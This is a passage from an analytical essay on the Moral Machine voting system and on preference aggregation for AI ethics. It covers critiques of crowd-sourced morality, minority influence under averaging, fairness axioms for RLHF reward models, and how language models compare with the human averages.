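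Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that popular opinion cannot make a choice right. They accuse many AI designers of the naturalistic fallacy, which is to infer what people ought to do from facts alone. Their example is the argument that few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have could repair such arguments, but they reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. They discuss the voting system by name and doubt that any method of aggregating preferences can avoid the problem, since preferences are facts about people. They also note that the system's designers call its decisions "credible" but never quite say that they are ethical.

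Their most telling example is race. If a culture places less value on members of a minority, the designers of a moral machine might try to keep that bias out by never mentioning race in their scenarios. Leaving race out is already an ethical choice, and Kim, Donaldson and Hooker say that the result is then neither an accurate record of the culture nor a set of values that anybody has justified. Designers who exclude racial preferences because they are wrong need to explain why preferences about gender and profession may stay.

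I think the objection refutes anyone who argues that a choice is right because it is popular.

The designers could also argue that when people disagree about the right answer and somebody must decide, a fair procedure can give the losers a reason to accept the result. Elections work this way, even when the winner isn't the best candidate. This argument rests on the ethical premise that the procedure is fair, so it doesn't derive values from facts alone. But the designers would then have to show that their procedure is fair, and elections come with open debate, published results and another election a few years later.

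*When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarizes the philosopher Hubert Etienne's argument that Moral Machine visitors reacted to the dilemmas without reasoning about what was right, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Etienne says people deal with ethical disagreement by reasoning and arguing, rather than voting on whose life to put first in a car crash. He adds that a machine is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes the decision. This is close to Rahwan's point about accountability, since nobody could sensibly hold 1.3 million website visitors responsible for a death.

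Etienne concludes that ethical decisions should stay with human drivers. Rigley is persuaded by Etienne's distinction between describing people's morals and prescribing what to do, but less so by his opposition to self-driving cars as a whole. Awad and colleagues argue against relying on drivers because a driver in a crash acts on reflex, whereas people can decide calmly beforehand what a car should do. That seems right, but it doesn't address the complaint about the missing debate.

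In the same article, Awad and colleagues "very much agree" that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle ethical trade-offs. They write that experts who cannot reach a consensus may use public preferences to break the tie, and that experts who go against those preferences will know they need to explain why. They also say that the Moral Machine answers are not enough on their own to inform the programming of cars.

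Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan co-wrote this article two years after the voting paper came out, and they do not cite that paper. A vote of last resort resembles a tie-breaker, so the two positions do not flatly contradict each other. But a tie-breaker is used after experts have considered a question and failed to agree, while the voting system would also decide questions that no expert had considered.

### What the German rules would remove

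Awad and colleagues compared the Moral Machine results with the report of the German government's ethics commission. The site's visitors and the commission both favour sacrificing animals to save people, but the public and the experts disagree about age. Visitors largely approved of sparing children at the expense of the elderly, while the commission prohibits any discrimination by age.

The commission's rule on personal features covers gender and physical or mental constitution as well as age. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. The law gives the protection of human life the highest priority, and if a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. Other matters remain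 open to dispute under the law, such as whether the car may consider how many lives are at risk.

These rules would remove most of the voting system's features. Eighteen of its 20 character types are people, and they differ only in personal characteristics such as age, gender, fitness and occupation. To comply, the system would have to merge the 18 counts into a single number of people. This would reduce the 23 features to six: the number of people, the number of dogs, the number of cats, the total, the victims' relation to the car, and whether they were crossing legally. Even the number of people could be challenged under the ban on offsetting victims.

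The team would also have to fit the models again. If a visitor had spared women over men, the two groups would be equal in the new model, and it would attribute the choice to something else, such as who was crossing legally. Such errors should largely cancel out over many voters, because the website varied legality independently of gender.

The German rules also expose a problem with using the vote as a last resort. Noothigattu and colleagues imagine that the law either dictates what to do or leaves the matter to the vote, but a ban on weighing age rules out a reason for choosing an outcome without dictating the outcome. If a car must hit either a girl or an elderly man and the law does not say which, a car that followed the procedure and applied the original weights would break the law. The ban has to be applied to the features before anyone fits a model. With the merged features, the girl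 and the elderly man would tie unless something else distinguished them.

A worldwide average causes problems even where no law forbids using a feature. Awad and colleagues looked at the five countries that the consulting firm KPMG had ranked as most ready for self-driving cars. Visitors from all five preferred to spare people who cross legally, but by different margins. The researchers suggest that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. The team could easily compute a separate average for each country, but it would first have to decide which society belongs in the loop.

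### Asking the people affected

The food-donation project applied the same approach to a much smaller society. 412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that passes donated food on to organizations such as food pantries. Noothigattu and Procaccia worked with Min Kyung Lee and others on a framework called WeBuildAI, which helps to decide where each donation should go. Noothigattu and colleagues describe it as an application of their method, and the differences are large:

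| | Moral Machine system | 412 Food Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1.3 million website visitors | A few dozen donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and employees |
| Alternatives | Groups of crash victims | Hundreds of organizations that could receive a donation |
| Comparisons per voter | About 14 | As many as 100 for many voters |
| Accuracy in predicting voters' comparisons | Not reported | About 90% |

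The participants knew the subject, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that they answered with exceptional care. The results also affected them directly. A volunteer who has to drive a donation across the city will notice if the algorithm ignores distance, and can complain to people able to change it. This arrangement is much closer to the social contract Rahwan had in mind.

This still does not fully put society in the loop. The 90 percent accuracy measures how well the models captured the participants' preferences, not whether the food went to the right places. Somebody also had to choose the few dozen participants. The groups that Noothigattu and colleagues list include the people who eat the food only through the organizations that serve them. Choosing participants would be even harder for cars, since nearly everyone who uses a road has a stake in the outcome.

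### Gaikwad's later work

Gaikwad, who did not co-write WeBuildAI, has also come to stress the role of the people affected. He founded and directs the Society-Centered AI Lab at the University of North Carolina. In the abstract of *Public Interest AI*, a Stony Brook University talk, he says that he and his colleagues create systems "through collaborative interaction with communities". He wants algorithms to fit the values of diverse communities, and he points out that technology and people's behavior influence each other.

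Gaikwad's interest in participation is older than the voting system. He lists work from 2015 onwards on Daemo, a self-governed online marketplace for paid tasks, including a 2017 paper on designing a constitution for it. He gave talks on "community-based designs" of AI and policy in 2021 and 2022, and on "pluralistic design" in 2023. His 2026 papers include one on whether language models understand abortion stigma, one proposing a framework for reproductive equity, and an audit of bias in the explanations that language models give in Indian and American science education. A fourth calls designers' choice of how to represent agents in systems of several language models a governance decision.

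On his page, Gaikwad presents the voting system as an achievement, under a heading about ethical decision-making "at a Societal Scale", and notes that a journal version is under revision. He does not reassess the system there or say whether working with communities should replace or only supplement the averaging of a million strangers' preferences.

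## What the case implies for learning human values

The voting system averages 1.3 million weight vectors into one. Little is lost if people mostly agree. If they belong to groups with different values, the average could be a fair compromise, or it could be roughly what the largest group wanted. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how much influence a minority keeps.

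### What a minority gets from the average

Feffer and colleagues divide people into a majority and a minority, and give all members of a group the same weight vector, of length 1. They assume that people choose without random errors, and that the difference between a dilemma's two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction.

Under these assumptions, the angle between the two groups' vectors determines how often they disagree. Groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree in half of all dilemmas (90/180), and groups 150 degrees apart disagree in five out of six. The average vector lies between the two, and the minority wins a disputed case whenever the average yields a different choice from the majority's. The share of disputed cases the minority wins is therefore the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors.

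Suppose outcomes differ in only two ways, how far they protect pedestrians over passengers and how far they protect people who obey the law. The majority, 70 percent of voters, cares only about pedestrians, with weights (1, 0). The other 30 percent care only about the law, with weights (0, 1). These two vectors are at right angles, and the average across all voters is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputed cases, or about 26 percent, slightly less than its share of the population.

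If the minority also wants to protect passengers over pedestrians, with weights of (−0.87, 0.5), the groups are 150 degrees apart. The average is (0.44, 0.15), only 18.8 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins about 12.5 percent of disputed cases. Most of the minority's weight goes into opposing the majority on pedestrians, where it is outnumbered. This lowers the average weight on pedestrians from 0.7 to 0.44 but cannot make it negative.

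| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in which they disagree | Disputed cases won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

So the minority has the least influence when it disagrees the most. Averaging still gives it more influence than majority rule would, because if people voted on each of these dilemmas separately, the minority would lose every disputed case at every angle.

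The result also depends on the vectors being equally long, but in the voting system, people who answer more consistently have longer vectors. If the minority's vector in the right-angle example were twice as long, the average would be (0.7, 0.6), and the minority would win 45 percent of disputed cases.

The minority does worse when people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues let each group report any vector of length 1. In the right-angle example, the majority could report (0.90, −0.43), pretending that it wants the car to hit people who obey the law. The average would then be (0.63, 0), which is the direction the majority wanted, and the minority would gain nothing. No other report would help the minority, so neither side has a reason to change, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

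Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every disputed case whenever such an equilibrium exists. For a 30 percent minority, it exists if the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart, as they are in both worked examples. At wider angles, no pair of reports is stable, because one group could always do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that the groups wouldn't need to coordinate, as long as people knew the group sizes and the direction of the average.

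Moral Machine visitors had no reason to do any of this, since the plan to build a voting system came after the website. This would become a concern if someone repeated the exercise and told people their answers would control cars.

Other ways of combining the vectors also have problems. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes an individual's incentive to lie. But with two uniform groups, the majority then always wins, even when everyone is honest. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen person would give the minority exactly 30 percent of disputed cases and give nobody a reason to lie. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance, and it would be hard to defend to the family of someone killed in a crash. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula is not enough, and that people with conflicting values also need ways to debate them.

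### Which fairness conditions hold

A simpler alternative to averaging individual models is to fit one model to everybody's comparisons at once, as the kidney-exchange project did. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that such pooling goes beyond what the model was meant to describe. The Thurstone-Mosteller model describes a single person, so fitting it to pooled comparisons treats a disagreement between two people as if one person had wavered.

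Two of the three authors had helped to design the voting system. They asked whether a model fitted to pooled comparisons by maximum likelihood meets four conditions from economics and social choice theory:

- Pareto efficiency holds. Roughly, if everybody prefers a to b, the model does not rank b above a.
- Monotonicity holds. Extra comparisons in which a beats b can only raise a and lower b relative to the other options.
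- Pairwise majority consistency fails. Even if the majority's choices on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the model may produce a different ranking.
- Separability fails. Two countries' data could each put a above b, while the combined data put b above a.

The majority condition fails because the model also responds to the size of a majority. It may have to override a narrow majority on one pair of alternatives to reflect a lopsided preference on another. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia see this as a trade-off and do not consider their counterexamples pathological.

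Their model gives each option a separate score, whereas the voting system has to use a weighted sum of features. Procaccia returned to the problem with new collaborators in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which proved that a pooled model under this restriction is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the Pareto condition. It may rank b above a even when every voter prefers a.

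This happens because changing a weight in a weighted sum moves the scores of all options that have the corresponding feature, so one option cannot be adjusted on its own. The fitting procedure minimizes the total error over all comparisons, so it may get a unanimous pair wrong if that reduces the error on many disputed pairs.

Averaging separate models, as the voting system does, avoids this failure. If each voter's weights put a ahead of b, the average weights do too, because an average of positive numbers is positive. This is a good argument for doing the extra work of modelling people individually, if the individual models are accurate.

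| Method | Respects unanimous preferences | Follows a consistent majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled comparisons, a free score for each option | Yes | No |
| Pooled comparisons, a weighted sum of features | No | No |
| Average of individual weight vectors | Yes | No |

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that uses a weighted sum and meets both conditions. It ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority contests, but it is limited to rankings that some set of weights could produce and that respect every unanimous preference.

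*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates the difference with two types of voter who agree on just one pair of options. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, the pooled model got the unanimous pair wrong in all 30 runs, while the new rule never got it wrong at any sample size. But respecting unanimity did not protect the worse-off type of voter in this case, because each method's top-ranked option was equally bad for them.

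### The same problem in language models

Developers also train language models on pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these choices by giving each response a score, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model typically uses the Bradley-Terry model, which works like Thurstone-Mosteller but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Developers usually pool all raters' comparisons, with no explicit voting step.

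Ge and colleagues consider this practice flawed because their proof covers the Bradley-Terry model. The proof applies directly if the features of a response are fixed and the reward model only learns how to weight them. Training often adjusts the features too, which gives the model more ways to match a preference that everyone shares but does not guarantee that it will.

If the fitted model can give each response any score, it ranks responses as a Borda count would. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) draws on this result. Developers who pool comparisons are then in effect using a Borda count without having chosen to. The Borda ranking of two options can depend on which others are available, so a developer could change which of two answers gets the higher reward by adding more answers of another kind to the training data. The same article mentions work from 2025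 that reduces the ranking's sensitivity to near-copies by weighting comparisons differently.

Researchers have also proposed replacements for the standard method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats the fairness conditions as constraints in an optimization problem. Any solution to its stricter version respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, and ranks an option first if it beats every other in a majority contest. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for results proportional to group sizes. Its method assigns probabilities to responses, so a minority's favourite can still appear some of the time.

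Sharing out a language model's answers in this way is easier to accept than choosing a random person's values for a car, because a crash decision happens once, while a language model answers millions of people. However, the fairness conditions apply only to the responses that people ranked, not to new responses, which make up most of what a language model produces.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to crashes. The researchers fitted a reward model to human judgments of 200 simulated scenarios and used it to train a driving program that was supposed to minimize casualties. The program chose the casualty-minimizing action in only 42.5 percent of test cases and often sacrificed the car's occupants instead. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who favoured self-sacrifice. Two raters are too few to reveal much about human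 values in general, but the result is a reminder that a reward model reflects the judgments of whoever supplied the comparisons.

### Whether weights capture moral reasoning

All of these methods assume that each person has stable preferences that a formula can represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, tested this by asking people to explain themselves. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about a patient matter, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs. Each patient was described by six features, such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Everybody saw the same second and third pairs, which the researchers picked because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers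 when shown them again.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. Several counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years, the average life expectancy on dialysis. Others weighted a feature differently depending on the rest of the case, for instance counting dependents only if they were young. A weighted sum of the six features cannot express any of these rules, since each extra dependent or year always adds the same amount to the total. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about which features matter while explaining their judgments.

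Keswani and colleagues list the voting system among the linear approaches they criticize. Twenty interviews can show that people reason in these ways but not how common it is. Many participants said that weighing features best described their own thinking, although they could not give exact weights. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network barely outperformed a weighted sum on the Moral Machine data. A linear model can evidently predict most choices without correctly describing the reasons for them.

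The four people who changed their minds are a bigger problem for the voting system. Someone who is still working out what matters has no settled weights, so 14 quick clicks can't reveal them. More clicks would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't give the person a chance to think. An interview does give them that chance, but nobody could interview 1.3 million people this way.

Fixed weights also ignore the circumstances of a decision. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) combine moral theories instead of voters, weighting each theory by how many people support it. They argue that these weights should change when a theory is unreliable in the situation at hand, and prove that such changes can lead to a choice that every theory opposes.

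In one example, a firefighting robot can reach only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. The left room contains insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade and could save many diabetics. The right room contains an unconscious patient. Under a purely consequentialist theory, which has a weight of 0.6, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. The other theory, with a weight of 0.4, is a mixed one based on rules where they exist and on predicted consequences otherwise. Under it, the left room scores 4 and the right room scores 3. The left room scores higher under both theories and has the higher weighted total, 2.2 to 1.2.

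But the robot's small computer is bad at predicting consequences. Szabo and Modgil therefore cut a theory's weight by 90% wherever its score depends on a prediction, then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1. For the left room, both scores depend on predictions, so rescaling restores the original weights and the total stays at 2.2. For the right room, the mixed theory's score comes from a rule to save lives, not a prediction. Its weight rises to 0.87 and the room's total to 2.61, so the robot goes to the right room.

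Szabo and Modgil defend this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. They think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. The defence is not very convincing for the robot, because rescaling hides that both scores for the left room are unreliable, and the right room gains mainly because the mixed theory uses larger numbers. Still, they raise a real problem. The voting system applies the same weights to all outcomes, which prevents it from overriding a unanimous preference in this way, but also from relying less on a feature that the car's sensors have trouble detecting.

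### Asking what people can accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study collective consent, which means deciding which options a society should permit at all, rather than looking for a single best compromise. Each voter rates the options and says which are acceptable. The result is a set of permitted options, of any size, from which somebody else chooses later. Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

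These voting rules protect minorities with a veto that grows with the size of the group. Under the basic version, 30 percent of voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all agree that more than 70 percent of the options are better. Another version strengthens the veto against options with little support and excludes any option that fewer than half of the voters accept. Under this version, the threshold for the same group falls from 70 to about 57 percent, even if everyone else accepts the option. Averaging doesn't protect minorities in this way, because the average can be the outcome that a minority considers worst.

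One of their five datasets comes from the Moral Machine. It has 137 voters, each represented by 24 weights learned from driving dilemmas. In each of 60 trials, these voters judge 100 sampled policies. No rule violated minority protection in any trial, not even simple majority approval. But on data from 301 people about kidney patients, majority approval violated minority protection in 37 of 60 trials.

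On the Moral Machine data, however, the basic veto was too permissive. In all 60 trials, it permitted at least one policy that most voters found unacceptable, although every trial also had a policy that all voters accepted. Combining the stronger veto with a test for clearly better options left only policies that all voters approved.

These results suggest that the 137 voters agreed on a good deal, in which case averaging their preferences would do little harm to a minority. But Dong and colleagues generated the approvals from the weights instead of asking the voters what they found acceptable. For example, they counted a certain share of each voter's top-ranked policies as acceptable. The amount of agreement depends partly on how they generated the approvals.

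### The crowd's average as a yardstick

Researchers also use the Moral Machine averages to test language models, a use that requires no decision about whose values a car should follow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models were closer to the human averages, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21 percent. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among smaller models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size and type, though almost all the models tested dated from 2024 and 2025.

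The study presents this as progress and suggests that designers can trade computing costs against "ethical reliability". That goes beyond what it measured. A model close to the average resembles the website's visitors, and whether its values are good depends on whether the visitors' choices were good. The study acknowledges that its measure is not a universal moral standard and that most visitors came from Western countries.

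A single distance also doesn't show which preferences differ. If a model's preference for women is 0.1 weaker than the visitors', that counts as much as a preference for humans over pets that is 0.1 weaker. Yet most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore gender, while hardly anyone wants cars to give less weight to whether they hit a person or a cat. Reporting the nine effects separately would be more informative.

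The average of the Moral Machine visitors' choices is a good descriptive measure when researchers use it to compare a model's choices with people's, without assuming that the people were right. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, but the visitors' choices provide a large, public reference point, broken down by age, politics, religion and country.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in three older models by telling them to answer as particular kinds of people, as described in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. Conservative and progressive visitors to the website had made similar choices. But OpenAI's GPT-4o gave very different answers under the two personas, and its preference for high-status characters reversed when it answered as a progressive. Its answers as a progressive were further from those of progressive visitors (a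 distance of 1.16) than its ordinary answers were from those of visitors overall (0.85). The model exaggerated a very small political divide, which is a flaw whatever one thinks of the visitors' choices.
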